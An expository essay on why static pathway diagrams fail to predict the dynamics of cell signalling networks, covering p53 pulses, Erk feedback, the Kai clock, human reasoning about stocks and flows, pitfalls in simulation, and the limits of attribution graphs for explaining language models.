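and the time to pass is about π/√μ. Cutting the excess to a quarter doubles the delay. On its own this would be weak evidence for hysteresis, because Goldbeter and Koshland's enzyme cycle also hesitates near its threshold and has no memory. The two separate thresholds are much stronger evidence.

Another prediction proved correct even though part of the wiring behind it was wrong. Novak and Tyson had predicted that uncopied DNA would raise the threshold for entering mitosis, and in the extracts the threshold rose from 40 nanomolar to between 80 and 100. They had attributed the effect to a phosphatase, but later work pointed to a different enzyme, Chk1, which acts on Wee1 and Cdc25. When Sha and colleagues imitated Chk1 in the model by doubling Wee1 and halving Cdc25, the threshold rose from 40 to 90 nanomolar.

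Apart from that correction, the experiments did not change the diagram of Cdc2, Wee1, Cdc25 and cyclin. They did change how the positive loops were understood. The loops were now seen as the reason a cell does not slip back out of mitosis as soon as its cyclin begins to fall.

### Pulses of p53 and NF-κB

A diagram of the loop between p53 and Mdm2 has the same two arrows whether p53 settles, pulses or stays high. *Linking signaling dynamics and cell fate decisions through single-cell imaging* (Bonsignore, Pozzi and colleagues, 2025) reviews what microscopes have shown in individual cells. After ionizing radiation, p53 in the human cell line MCF-7 rises and falls with a period of about 5.5 hours, and a larger dose changes neither the period nor the height of the pulses. *Ultradian oscillations and pulses* (2014) gives a period of about four hours. The rhythm seems to die away in measurements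 on whole populations because the cells drift out of step and their pulses blur in the average.

Purvis, Karhohs and colleagues (2012), in *p53 dynamics control cell fate*, tested whether the pulses matter by turning them into a steady signal. They used Nutlin-3a, a drug that keeps Mdm2 from binding p53. The drug weakens an arrow already in the diagram, but the diagram does not show how much of the drug to add or when, so they used a computational model to work out a sequence of precisely timed doses.

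Cells with pulses of p53 recovered from the DNA damage, while those with sustained p53 often became senescent, meaning that they stopped dividing for good. Genes that halt the cell cycle responded to both patterns, but genes associated with senescence responded more strongly to sustained p53. The diagram was correct, but it did not show how p53 levels changed over time, and the cell's fate depended on that.

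Other evidence supports this but is only correlational. In irradiated mice, p53 pulses in the intestine, which resists radiation, and stays high in the thymus and spleen, which are sensitive to it. Cancer cell lines whose p53 oscillates under the chemotherapy drug etoposide are also less sensitive to it than lines whose p53 keeps rising. But these tissues and cell lines also differ in many other ways. The pattern of p53 is also not always enough to predict a cell's fate. Hanson and Batchelor (2022), in *Coordination of MAPK and p53 dynamics in the cellular responses*, note that different stresses can produce the same p53 dynamics but different fates, which suggests that cells combine p53 with information from other pathways.

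NF-κB, a family of proteins that switch on genes in inflammation and immunity, has a similar negative loop. Proteins called IκB hold NF-κB outside the nucleus. When an inflammatory signal triggers the destruction of IκB, NF-κB enters the nucleus and switches on the genes for new IκB. In some cells NF-κB moves in and out of the nucleus about every 1.5 hours, while other cells in the same uniform population respond differently. When researchers used pulses of the inflammatory signal TNF-α to make NF-κB oscillate in blood stem cells, they could push more of the cells towards particular types. TNF-α also acts through routes other than NF-κB, so this experiment is less direct evidence than the p53 experiment. Bonsignore and colleagues consider the evidence that NF-κB dynamics play a role in cell fate strong overall, but they note that many studies never linked a cell's dynamics to its fate.

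### The same amount of light in different pulses

A steady signal delivers more in total than pulses of the same height, so a cell that responds differently to the two may be responding to the total amount rather than the timing. An experimenter who controls the signal with light can keep the total the same in both cases.

In *Anti-resonance in developmental signaling regulates cell fate decisions* (2026), Rosen, Witteveen and colleagues attached a light-sensitive protein to a receptor of the Wnt pathway, which helps direct embryo development. Blue light switches the pathway on, and darkness switches it off. In their simple drawing of the pathway, Wnt inhibits a group of proteins called the destruction complex, the complex removes the protein β-catenin, and β-catenin activates genes. From this drawing, a reader would expect more Wnt to mean more gene activity, and would have no reason to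 expect the rhythm of the signal to matter.

Rosen and colleagues wrote rate equations for the pathway, fitted them to data from cells exposed to one long stretch of light, and then simulated pulses. For any given share of time in the light, the model predicted the least gene activity at an intermediate rhythm, about one pulse every six hours. To test this, they grew human kidney-derived cells in a plate that could deliver a different light pattern to each of its 96 wells. Gene activity in the cells also dipped at an intermediate rhythm, but a faster one than predicted, between one pulse every three hours and one every hour. They call this dip anti-resonance.

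In human embryonic stem cells the effect was much stronger. After 24 hours with the light on 55% of the time, fast and slow pulses had both turned the cells into mesoderm, an early tissue of the embryo. With a pulse about every three hours (roughly 99 minutes of light and 81 of darkness), a marker of mesoderm was much lower. After 48 hours the cells had become mesoderm under every pattern, so the three-hour rhythm may only delay the change.

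A smaller model, which uses one variable for everything between the light and β-catenin, shows how the dip can arise. Long pulses give β-catenin time to reach its highest level, and the genes respond steeply to it. With shorter pulses, it never gets that high. But when the pulses are very short, the dark gaps are too brief for the pathway to switch off, and it behaves almost as if the light were always on. The dip appears only if the switch-off rate is below a certain multiple of the switch-on rate, so a change in either rate can remove the dip without changing any arrow in the diagram.

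Rosen and colleagues had not yet tested this mechanism by blocking individual steps, and their idea that it filters out stray signals in embryos is speculation. Neither point affects the main result, that cells with the same wiring responded differently to the same total amount of light depending on its rhythm.

Rhythm also matters in the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, whose cells gather into a multicellular body in response to pulses of the molecule cAMP. Yamashita, Shimane and Muramoto (2025), in *Optogenetic control of cAMP oscillations reveals frequency-selective transcription factor dynamics in Dictyostelium*, controlled these pulses with light. Frequent pulses made cells aggregate even when only a few dozen were present. The gene-regulating protein GtaC moves in and out of the nucleus with the pulses, and it followed slow rhythms better than fast ones. Shortening the interval between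 pulses from six minutes to four could be enough to alter gene expression.

### One cascade and two growth factors

PC-12 cells, which come from a rat tumour, divide when they receive epidermal growth factor (EGF). When they receive nerve growth factor (NGF), they differentiate, growing long extensions like those of nerve cells. Both factors act through the same cascade, in which the protein Raf activates Mek and Mek activates Erk. With EGF, Erk becomes active for a few minutes and then mostly switches off, while with NGF it stays partly active.

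Santos, Verveer and Bastiaens (2007), in *Growth factor-induced MAPK network topology shapes Erk response determining PC-12 cell fate*, measured the arrows in both situations. They reduced the amount of each protein in turn and recorded the activity of all three. A reduction spreads through the whole network, so a change in Raf after a loss of Erk might come from Erk itself or from Mek. A method called modular response analysis separates the two. As long as the experimenter has not altered Raf directly, small changes obey

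change in Raf = (Mek on Raf) × (change in Mek) + (Erk on Raf) × (change in Erk)

where the changes are proportional ones. Reducing Mek gives one such equation and reducing Erk gives another, which is enough to find the two unknown effects. The same procedure works for Mek and Erk. The table gives the 68% ranges that Santos and colleagues calculated for four of the effects. A value of 1 means that a 1% rise in one protein's activity raises the other's by 1%, with the third held constant.

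| Effect | EGF, 5 minutes | NGF, 5 minutes | NGF, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raf on Mek | 0.78 to 1.52 | 1.01 to 3.02 | 2.97 to 9.11 |
| Mek on Erk | 0.88 to 1.10 | 0.47 to 1.59 | 0.20 to 0.98 |
| Erk on Mek | −0.79 to −0.07 | −1.41 to −0.17 | −5.85 to −1.59 |
| Erk on Raf | −0.88 to −0.32 | 0.16 to 0.35 | 0.31 to 0.43 |

The effect of Erk on Raf is negative with EGF and positive with NGF, so the loop through all three proteins changes sign with the stimulus.

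These numbers rest on a linearization that assumes small changes around a steady state, and the experiment fit neither assumption well. Some of the reductions cut a protein's activity by more than two thirds, and the EGF measurements come from the peak of a short burst. The exact values therefore deserve little weight. The signs have better support, because Santos and colleagues tested predictions that follow from them.

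A positive feedback loop can make a network bistable, and the cells behaved that way when given NGF. Erk activity rose gradually across the population as the EGF dose increased, but above a threshold dose of NGF, the cells split into two groups, one with low activity and one with high. When Santos and colleagues neutralized the growth factor after ten minutes, Erk activity fell to almost nothing in cells given EGF, but 38% of it remained in cells given NGF. A drug that shut down the NGF receptor left about 40% if added after Erk had become fully active, but not if added earlier.

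Santos and colleagues could also swap the cells' fates. When they blocked the enzyme protein kinase C, the Erk response to NGF became brief and the cells divided. Activating the enzyme prolonged the response to EGF, and the cells differentiated. Activating it without any growth factor did not have this effect, so they concluded that protein kinase C enables the positive loop from outside.

Whether the wiring really changed depends on how much the diagram includes. The measured arrows include indirect effects, and Erk may well act on Raf by one route that raises its activity and another that lowers it. A larger diagram could show both routes, with protein kinase C controlling one of them, and would be the same for EGF and NGF. The measured effect would then change sign because the relative strengths of the two routes changed. The larger diagram would remove the contradiction, but a reader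 would still need to know those strengths to tell whether Erk raises or lowers Raf activity overall.

Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2015), in *Frequency modulation of ERK activation dynamics rewires cell fate*, followed Erk activity in individual PC-12 cells and found that EGF and NGF each produced both brief and lasting responses, though brief ones were more common with EGF and lasting ones with NGF. They reproduced much of this variety by simulating 1,000 cells with the same equations but slightly different amounts of each protein. For these cells, even a diagram drawn for one growth factor is compatible with two kinds of response.

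Ryu and colleagues then delivered the growth factors in pulses. Steady EGF does not make the cells differentiate, but three-minute pulses of EGF did when they were separated by pauses of 10 or 20 minutes and repeated for 13 hours. Pauses of 3 or 60 minutes did not work. Their model and measurements suggest that pulsed EGF worked without the positive loop, because each new pulse reactivated Erk after it had faded. The sign of the feedback matters for cell fate mainly because it affects how long Erk stays active, and an experimenter can get a similar effect by timing the input. Erk is not the whole explanation, however, because pulses of weak NGF did not lead to robust differentiation, even though they should have produced about as much total Erk activity as pulses of strong NGF.

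The pulse experiments also showed that the diagram was missing an arrow. The first peak of Erk activity was the same height at high and low doses of EGF, but over repeated pulses the later peaks shrank more at the high dose. If Erk alone controlled the negative feedback, equal peaks should have led to equal feedback. Ryu and colleagues therefore added an arrow from the receptor to the feedback. A model without it could not reproduce the difference, whatever strength they gave the feedback. They would not have seen this difference under steady stimulation, because the cells then varied too much.

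A third growth factor, FGF2, produces a different mixture of responses. *Temporal perturbation of ERK dynamics reveals network architecture of FGF2/MAPK signaling* (2019) explains them by a simple negative feedback inside the cell and interactions between FGF2 and its receptors outside it.

### A clock that runs without its genes

Cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, keep a daily rhythm with three proteins, KaiA, KaiB and KaiC. The accepted diagram showed KaiC repressing the genes for KaiB and for KaiC itself. Like the repressilator, this is a negative loop delayed by gene expression, and biologists had found similar loops in the clocks of many other organisms. The diagram included the negative loop that sustained oscillations need, so nothing appeared to be missing.

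In 2005 Nakajima and colleagues mixed the three purified proteins with ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy and phosphate. The amount of phosphate on KaiC rose and fell with a period of about a day. *A Cyanobacterial Circadian Clock Based on the Kai Oscillator* reports that the rhythm lasted for at least three cycles and kept nearly the same period at different temperatures, as a biological clock should. Mutant forms of KaiC that change the clock's period in living bacteria produced matching periods in the test tube. The mixture contained no DNA or messenger RNA, and the amounts of the proteins stayed constant (*Monomer-Shuffling and Allosteric Transition in KaiC Circadian Oscillation*, 2007), so the loop in the accepted diagram could not have been running.

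The loop that biologists had drawn is real, but a different loop sets the clock's pace, and it works by changing proteins that already exist. KaiA helps KaiC acquire phosphates at two sites in a fixed order, which gives KaiC four forms. One of these forms, together with KaiB, inhibits KaiA, and KaiC then loses its phosphates until KaiA can act again. A diagram with one node for each protein hides this sequence because all four forms of KaiC share a node. A diagram with a node for each form could show the loop, so this failure is only weak evidence against static diagrams in general.

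The gene loop still has a role in the cell. In continuous darkness, when the bacteria stop making RNA and protein, KaiC keeps cycling much as it does in the test tube. In the light, the amounts of KaiB and KaiC also rise and fall. *Elucidating the Ticking of an In Vitro Circadian Clockwork* notes that the purified clock stops if there is too little of either protein, but it left open whether the gene loop is necessary in the light. *Circadian oscillator proteins across the kingdoms of life* describes strains in which KaiC no longer cycles between its forms but gene activity still has a daily rhythm, though sometimes a weaker one. A complete diagram needs both loops, and finding out how much each contributes requires measurements under each condition.

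## Can people work out a loop's behaviour in their heads, or must they simulate it?

Tyson and colleagues wrote that the dynamics of cell networks are "impossible to understand by intuitive reasoning alone". This is partly a claim about people, but they did not test any. They presented circuits whose equations give surprising answers. They also hoped that their review would improve readers' intuition, so their claim may be less true of someone who has worked with the equations for years than of someone who has only seen the wiring diagram.

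No published experiment seems to have tested how well biologists can predict a network's behaviour from its pathway diagram. There is little research on how people reason about feedback loops in general. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on simpler tasks, such as working out how a machine moves or when a shop is fullest.

### Following the arrows one at a time

When people have to work out from a still drawing how one part of a machine will move, they seem to go through the drawing piece by piece. They take longer and make more mistakes when the part comes late in the chain of causes. They typically look at that part and the ones before it, but not the ones after it. People break the task up in the same way whether their spatial ability is good or poor.

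Tracing causes one step at a time works for a car's brakes, where the chain of causes has an end. In a loop, it shows only whether the feedback is positive or negative. Suppose X activates R and R inhibits X. Then X rises, so R rises, so X falls, so R falls, so X rises again. With constant decay rates and no hidden steps, such a loop always settles to a steady state, even though this reasoning makes it sound like an oscillator.

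Much the same arrow-by-arrow account fits a circuit whose output barely changes. In Tyson and colleagues' example of homeostasis, R inhibits the enzyme that makes it, and the signal is the demand for R. Solving the equations with their parameters shows that a threefold rise in demand lowers R by only about 5%. The account also fits the three-gene ring, which can oscillate indefinitely. These circuits differ in how strong each effect is and how long it takes, and the arrows don't show either.

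### When is the shop fullest?

The rate equation for a protein subtracts its rate of removal from its rate of production. System dynamics, a field that simulates systems such as businesses and economies in the same way, calls the accumulated amount a stock and the rates that change it flows. Reading a rate equation therefore requires some understanding of accumulation. In 2000, Booth Sweeney and Sterman found that fewer than half of a group of graduate students at an elite university could sketch the water level in a bathtub from graphs of its inflow and outflow.

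Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, looked for the cause by giving 173 students, mostly MIT graduate students, a graph of how many people entered and left a department store in each of 30 minutes. All had taken calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Almost all of them could read the graph, with 96% correctly identifying when the most people entered and 95% when the most people left. But only 44% could say when the most people were in the store, and only 31% when the fewest were.

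These questions need no calculation. The number of people in the store rises as long as more people enter than leave, so it peaks where the two lines cross, at minute 13. But 29% of the students chose minute 8, when arrivals exceeded departures by the most. Cronin and colleagues call this mistake the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock follows the same pattern as its flows.

The same mistake in a cell would be to expect a protein's level to peak when its production most exceeds its removal. In Tyson and colleagues' adapting circuit, this gap is largest at the moment the signal doubles, but the response peaks about half a time unit later, when removal has caught up with production.

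Cronin and colleagues then varied the task. The table shows the share of correct answers to the two questions about the number of people in the store, or the equivalent quantity in the other stories.

| Version | Participants | When highest? | When lowest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original line graph, 30 minutes | 173 | 44% | 31% |
| Simpler line graph, 12 minutes | 63 | 52% | 41% |
| Same data as a bar graph | 64 | 69% | 55% |
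| Same data as a table | 78 | 54% | 45% |
| Same data in sentences | 59 | 47% | 42% |
| Original data, store (undergraduates) | 18 | 22% | 17% |
| Original data, bathtub (undergraduates) | 13 | 23% | 31% |
| Original data, two cars (undergraduates) | 16 | 38% | 31% |

The bar graph may have helped a little, but its advantage over the simpler line graph was not statistically significant. The last three groups are too small to rule out a moderate effect of the story.

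Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the mistakes either. In another experiment, 32 undergraduates could leave a one-hour session as soon as they had answered everything correctly. On their first attempt, 16% correctly said when the store was fullest and 13% when it was emptiest. After each attempt they learned which answers were wrong, and by the sixth attempt these shares had reached 81% and 84%. The remaining students had not succeeded by the end of the hour.

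The store problem has one stock and no feedback, so a cell network should be harder. But the MIT students took the test at the start of a course on simulation, so their results show little about trained modellers. Biologists may do no better than other educated people. People with more years of medical education did no better on similar problems than those with fewer.

### Arrows that point to a stock

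Many people who teach systems thinking use causal-loop diagrams, in which arrows connect named quantities. They often label an arrow S if a change in the first quantity moves the second in the same direction, and O if it moves the second in the opposite direction. Richardson's *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited* repeats his 1986 criticism that these labels are false for some arrows.

His example is an epidemic in which nobody recovers. The infection rate has an S arrow to the number of sick people, because more infections mean more sick people. Suppose there are 1,000 people and the weekly infection rate is 0.001 times the number of healthy people times the number of sick people. With 100 people sick, the rate is 90 a week. It reaches 250 when half the population is sick and falls back to 90 when 900 are sick. In the second half of the epidemic, the infection rate falls while the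 number of sick people keeps rising, so the two move in opposite directions despite the S arrow.

The label fails because the infection rate is a flow and the number of sick people is a stock. Richardson argues that every complete feedback loop contains a stock, so almost every loop with these labels has at least one wrong arrow. One modeller he describes avoids the error by defining S and O relative to what would otherwise have happened. For example, when infections increase, fewer people remain healthy than otherwise would have. Richardson thinks this wording hides the problem. He prefers either plus and minus signs, which can also mean "adds to" and "subtracts from", with boxes around the stocks, or a diagram that shows stocks and flows explicitly.

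The same misreading is possible in cell biology. When a gene's messenger RNA falls, its protein keeps rising as long as the cell makes the protein faster than it removes it. But a reader may take an arrow from the RNA to the protein to mean that the protein falls whenever the RNA does. The signs in a Jacobian are not open to this misreading, because they describe effects on rates. Richardson argued from logic and did not test readers, but the students in the store experiments made much the same mistake.

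### What people expect of a cycle

People often include loops when they draw causes. Rehder and Martin (2011), in *A Generative Model of Causal Cycles*, cite a study in which 65% of people's drawings of mental disorders such as depression contained loops. To study how people reason about loops, Rehder and Martin taught 96 undergraduates about invented categories, such as a kind of star called a Myastar. Each category had four typical features, two of which caused each other, while a third caused the fourth. Half of the students learned that each cause worked 75% of the time, and the other half that it always worked. The students then rated from 0 to 100 how likely various items were to belong to the category.

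When causes worked 75% of the time, items with all four features scored 95.3 on average. Items missing one feature scored 33.9, but items missing two causally linked features scored 69.4. When the causes always worked, the last two scores were 21.1 and 66.6. The students expected linked features to be present together or absent together. This is sensible for two things that strengthen each other, because a positive loop of two activators can have one steady state with both high and another with both low.

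However, people may reach this answer without imagining how the loop gets there. *Reasoning With Causal Cycles* reports four further experiments on categories of this kind. People's judgements fitted models of how often each combination of features occurs at equilibrium better than they fitted models that unfold the cycle over time. People who think only about where a loop ends up may do well with a switch but badly with an oscillator, which never settles.

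This evidence is indirect, because the participants judged category membership and did not predict what would happen next. Rehder and Martin also used only positive loops. In *Causal learning from interventions and dynamics in continuous time*, Bramley, Mayrhofer and Gerstenberg (2017) studied events over time, but they looked at the reverse problem, in which participants acted on a device and worked out from the results which parts affected which.

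These experiments moderately support Tyson and colleagues' claim as it applies to untrained readers. Many educated people misjudge a single stock, and people can't tell by following a loop's arrows whether it will settle at a steady level or oscillate. No one has tested whether experienced biologists can do better with a familiar network.

### What a simulation needs

A biologist can answer some questions about a network without knowing any parameter values, but has to simulate the network to answer most others. In a simulation, a computer uses the current amount of each molecule to calculate how fast each amount is changing, updates the amounts for a small step forward in time, and repeats. It needs an equation for each molecule that changes, a value for every parameter and a starting amount for every molecule.

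The wiring diagram of Tyson and colleagues' negative-feedback oscillator leaves out much of what determines its behaviour. A signal raises X, X activates Y, Y activates R, and R lowers X. The three equations contain 14 parameters, and a simulation also needs the strength of the signal and three starting amounts. Writing the equations also requires choosing whether R slows X's synthesis or speeds up its destruction. Tyson and colleagues chose destruction. In their model, at a signal of 2, the active form of R swings between 0.01 and 0.28.

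The size of the time step matters too. Suppose dR/dt = 1 − R and R starts at 0. The true solution rises smoothly towards 1 and never passes it. With steps of 1.5 time units, the calculated values are 1.5, 0.75, 1.13 and 0.94, a damped oscillation that comes entirely from the arithmetic. With steps of 2.5, they are 2.5, −1.25 and 4.38, and the swings keep growing. Modellers can detect this error by shortening the step and checking whether the answer changes. Someone who follows a loop in their head can make a similar mistake by letting each molecule respond fully before considering the next one.

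Published equations can also contain errors. In Tyson and colleagues' review, the printed equation for X in the oscillator has a plus sign instead of a minus sign before the term for X's destruction by R. Anyone who copied it would find X growing without limit. The equation for another circuit, in which two proteins activate each other, contains an X that is not part of that circuit. Both look like misprints, and a reader who knows what the circuits are meant to do can easily correct them. Modellers can avoid copying errors by sharing their models as computer files, and an online database lists seven models for Tyson and colleagues' review.

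Such problems are common. In 2021 Tiwari and colleagues reported trying to reproduce 455 published models of biological processes. They could reproduce 51% from the information in the papers, and another 12% after correcting the models themselves or getting help from the original modellers. Missing parameter values and missing starting amounts were among the main reasons the rest failed. No one can check the predictions of a model they can't run, though a reproducible model may still be wrong about the cell.

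### Different parameters that fit the same data

Even good data may not determine the parameters. Suppose that a cell switches on a gene, makes messenger RNA at a rate α, and makes protein from it at a rate β per copy:

dm/dt = α − δm

dp/dt = βm − γp

Here m is the amount of RNA and p the amount of protein, and both start at zero. The average lifetimes of the RNA and the protein are 1/δ and 1/γ. The curve of p against time stays the same if δ and γ swap values, and it depends on α and β only through their product. An experimenter who measures only the protein therefore can't tell which lifetime is which or find α and β separately, however precise the measurements are.

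This ambiguity affects some predictions but not others. Suppose that either the RNA or the protein has a lifetime of one hour, and the other has a lifetime of ten hours. If a drug stops the cell from making protein but leaves the RNA alone, 90% of the protein remains after an hour if the protein is the longer-lived molecule, and 37% if it is the shorter-lived one. Measuring this decay would therefore show which lasts longer. But for a ring of three such genes, the condition for oscillation is the same in both cases, so a modeller can predict whether the ring will oscillate without knowing which molecule lasts longer.

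In 2007 Gutenkunst and colleagues reported a similar pattern in all 17 systems biology models they examined. Each model's behaviour depended strongly on a few combinations of parameters and very weakly on many others, so even a large amount of ideal data would often leave many individual values uncertain. They suggested that modellers focus more on how well the data constrain a model's predictions than on the individual parameters.

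### Why one run is not enough

A single simulation shows what happens for one set of parameters from one starting point. In Tyson and colleagues' circuit of two proteins that activate each other, the equation with the stray X removed is

dR/dt = 0.4E + 0.01S − R

where E is the active share of the other protein, which rises steeply with R. At a signal of 8, a run that starts with R at 0.17 settles at about 0.10, and one that starts at 0.18 settles at about 0.47. The parameter list in their review gives no starting amounts. Someone who tried only a low one would conclude that the circuit barely responds to the signal.

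Repeating the run at different signal strengths is called a parameter scan, and its results make up a bifurcation diagram. Here the low state disappears when the signal rises above about 10.1, while the high state persists even if the signal returns to zero. The circuit is therefore a one-way switch, which no single run at a signal of 8 would show.

Scans can also explain the behaviour of much larger networks. Tyson and colleagues modelled the control of the cell cycle and plotted the steady activity of Cdc2 with cyclin B against the size of the cell. On their scale, a newborn cell has a size of 0.73 and rests in a state of very low activity. As it grows, that state disappears and the cell moves to one of moderate activity, in which it copies its DNA. At a size of 1.25 this state disappears too, and the network begins a large oscillation in which activity rises sharply, driving the cell into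 mitosis, and then falls. The cell divides at a size of 1.46 into two cells of size 0.73. A single run would show the activity rising and falling, but not that growth drives the cycle by removing one resting state after another.

Tyson and colleagues add that however complicated a network is, its signal-response curve is made up of only a few kinds of bifurcation. A biologist can therefore learn to recognize the kinds of change that a scan reveals, even if they can't tell from the diagram alone where those changes will occur.

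Scanning every parameter at once is impractical. Trying ten values for each of the oscillator's 14 parameters would take 10¹⁴ runs, or about 3,000 years at a thousand runs a second. Modellers often sample parameter sets at random instead, as Ma and colleagues did when they searched for adapting networks. If there are data to fit, modellers can keep all the sets that fit, called an ensemble, and run each one. The unknown parameters matter less if every set gives the same prediction, but if the predictions differ, as they would for the two versions of the gene above when the drug is added, the modeller knows which experiment to do next. An ensemble can't correct an error in the wiring or equations that all its sets share.

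### On-off models

Logical models, such as the Boolean ones that Ahnert and Fink used, need no rate constants. Sánchez and Thieffry, whom Tyson and colleagues cite, used logical models to study pattern formation in the fruit fly embryo. A person can work through every possible state of a small logical model by hand. The table compares on-off models of three circuits with their simplest rate equations. In the on-off models, one component changes at a time. The rate equations leave out messenger RNA and assume that each component decays at a constant rate.

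| Circuit | On-off model | Rate equations |
|---|---|---|
| Two genes that repress each other | Always two resting states | One or two stable steady states, depending on the parameters |
| Three genes that repress each other in a ring | Always ends up cycling | Settles or oscillates, depending on the parameters |
| X activates R, R inhibits X | Always cycles | Always settles |

For the two gene circuits, the on-off model finds the most interesting behaviour without any parameters, but it doesn't show that gradual repression would remove that behaviour. For the pair in the last row, the model is wrong for every choice of parameters in those rate equations. In the model, X switches R on, R switches X off, R then switches off because X is off, and X comes on again. A reader following the arrows would predict the same cycle and be wrong for the same reason, because real molecules can settle at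 intermediate levels. An on-off model is a quick way to find behaviours worth checking, but a cycle in the model is only weak evidence that the cell will oscillate.

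## Which nonlinear steps does an attribution graph leave out?

The numbers on the arrows of an attribution graph resemble the slopes in a Jacobian because they describe a system near one state, here the state of a language model as it processes one prompt. In the ring of three genes, the slopes at the steady state showed when oscillation would begin but not how large the swings would become. An attribution graph has the same limitation. It also has another, because researchers deliberately set some of the slopes to zero when they compute it.

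### Building the graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, gives the most detailed account of the method and applies it to a small 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. In a typical layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then recalculates the numbers at each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that passes up through the layers.

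Many of the artificial neurons in an MLP respond to several unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues train a more readable substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, which is made of features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. Training rewards the transcoder for reproducing the outputs of the real MLPs and penalizes it for using many features at once. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active at an average token, and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%.

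Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives the replacement model, a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on text where the original 18-layer model picked the right next token with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model's top choice matched the original's in about half of the cases.

The transcoder's approximation of the MLP is too inaccurate for explaining one particular output. For each prompt, the method therefore adds back the difference between the real MLP's output and the transcoder's as a constant at every layer and position. In the graph, these error terms are nodes with arrows going out but none coming in, because the method can't explain where they come from.

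The next step is to freeze two other parts of the model. An attention head outputs a weighted mix of the information at the available positions, with weights that add up to 1. These weights form the attention pattern, which depends on the text in a nonlinear way. The model also repeatedly normalizes the residual stream, which means rescaling it to a standard size by dividing it by a number that depends on the stream itself. Ameisen and colleagues record the attention weights and the divisors on the prompt and treat them as constants from then on.

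Only multiplication and addition now separate one feature from the next. The edge from a source feature to a target feature is

edge = (activation of the source) × (weight from source to target)

where the weight adds up all the routes between them through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its total input.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is pruning. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. For one prompt about an acronym, the pruned graph had 55 nodes, and raising the threshold from 80% to 95% would have left 236. To save memory, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* computes edges for only the 7,500 most influential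 features before pruning.

### Exact on one prompt

Before pruning, the version with error terms and frozen values gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. The exact match isn't evidence that the graph shows the right mechanism, because the error terms would make up the difference for any transcoder, however bad.

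In the one remaining kind of nonlinear step, a feature outputs its total input if that exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise. Suppose the threshold is 4 and a feature receives inputs of 3 and 2, so its activation is 5. Removing the input of 2 leaves 3, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls to 0 rather than to 3, as the edge of 2 would suggest. Rerunning the replacement model reveals this drop, but the graph doesn't, because it doesn't show thresholds. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* freezes this step as well.

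Frozen normalization causes a different error. Suppose the residual stream is a vector of only two numbers, 3 and 4, and the model divides each by the vector's length, 5, to get 0.6 and 0.8. If a feature supplied the 4, removing it leaves only the 3 and reduces the length to 3, so the model's result is 1. With the divisor frozen at 5, the predicted result is still 0.6.

Frozen attention can hide a cause completely. Suppose a head at the end of the prompt mixes information from two earlier positions, one with a value of 2 and the other with a value of 0. It gives the first a weight of 0.9, so its output is 1.8, and the graph shows an edge of 1.8 from the feature that supplied the value. Another feature, at the end of the prompt, raises that weight from 0.5 to 0.9. Without it, the output would be 1.0. This feature gets no edge, so a reader would expect removing it to change nothing.

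Here the graph is wrong even for small changes, unlike an ordinary linearization, which fails only for large ones. Weakening the second feature slightly would lower the output slightly, but the graph shows no effect.

### Prompts that the graphs fail to explain

Ameisen and colleagues write that frozen attention makes many of their graphs "essentially useless". In one example, Haiku reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and continues with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output, which show that the model copied the name but not why it chose that word. It chose "Sally" because "Sally" had followed "Aunt" before, and this acts through the attention pattern, which the graph treats as fixed. Earlier methods had already explained this behaviour in much simpler models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their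 graph could count as a step backwards.

They also asked Haiku when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question. It doesn't show how the model told 1945 apart from the other years, which is what a reader would most want to know.

A third failure is that attribution graphs show only active features, so they leave out both suppressed features and the suppression itself. A pathway diagram, by contrast, would show a repressed gene. In Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. On a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are off, which may be why the model answers. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin", and they can add inactive features to a graph by hand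 once they suspect which ones matter.

Sometimes the transcoder itself fails. When a user wrote in scrambled capital letters to ask for malware, Haiku refused. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal back to its source because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms.

### Predictions that interventions confirmed

For their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts in which attention was not the main part of the explanation. The graphs predicted a good deal on these prompts. The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph has a path from each of the last three words to its initial. Suppressing the features for one of these words weakened the features for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the features for "DA", as the graph implied. "National" had almost no influence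 in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect it acts mainly through attention.

For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one path from "sport" to sports in general and another from Jordan to basketball. Suppressing the start of either path made "basketball" much less likely and had less effect on the other path.

In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path deals with the last digit of the sum and others with its approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the paths for size stayed mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. Adding 9 to itself would give the 8, but by the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92 (since 6 + 6 = 12), and Haiku answered 91. The graph was a good guide to which part of the answer would change, but not to the new digit.

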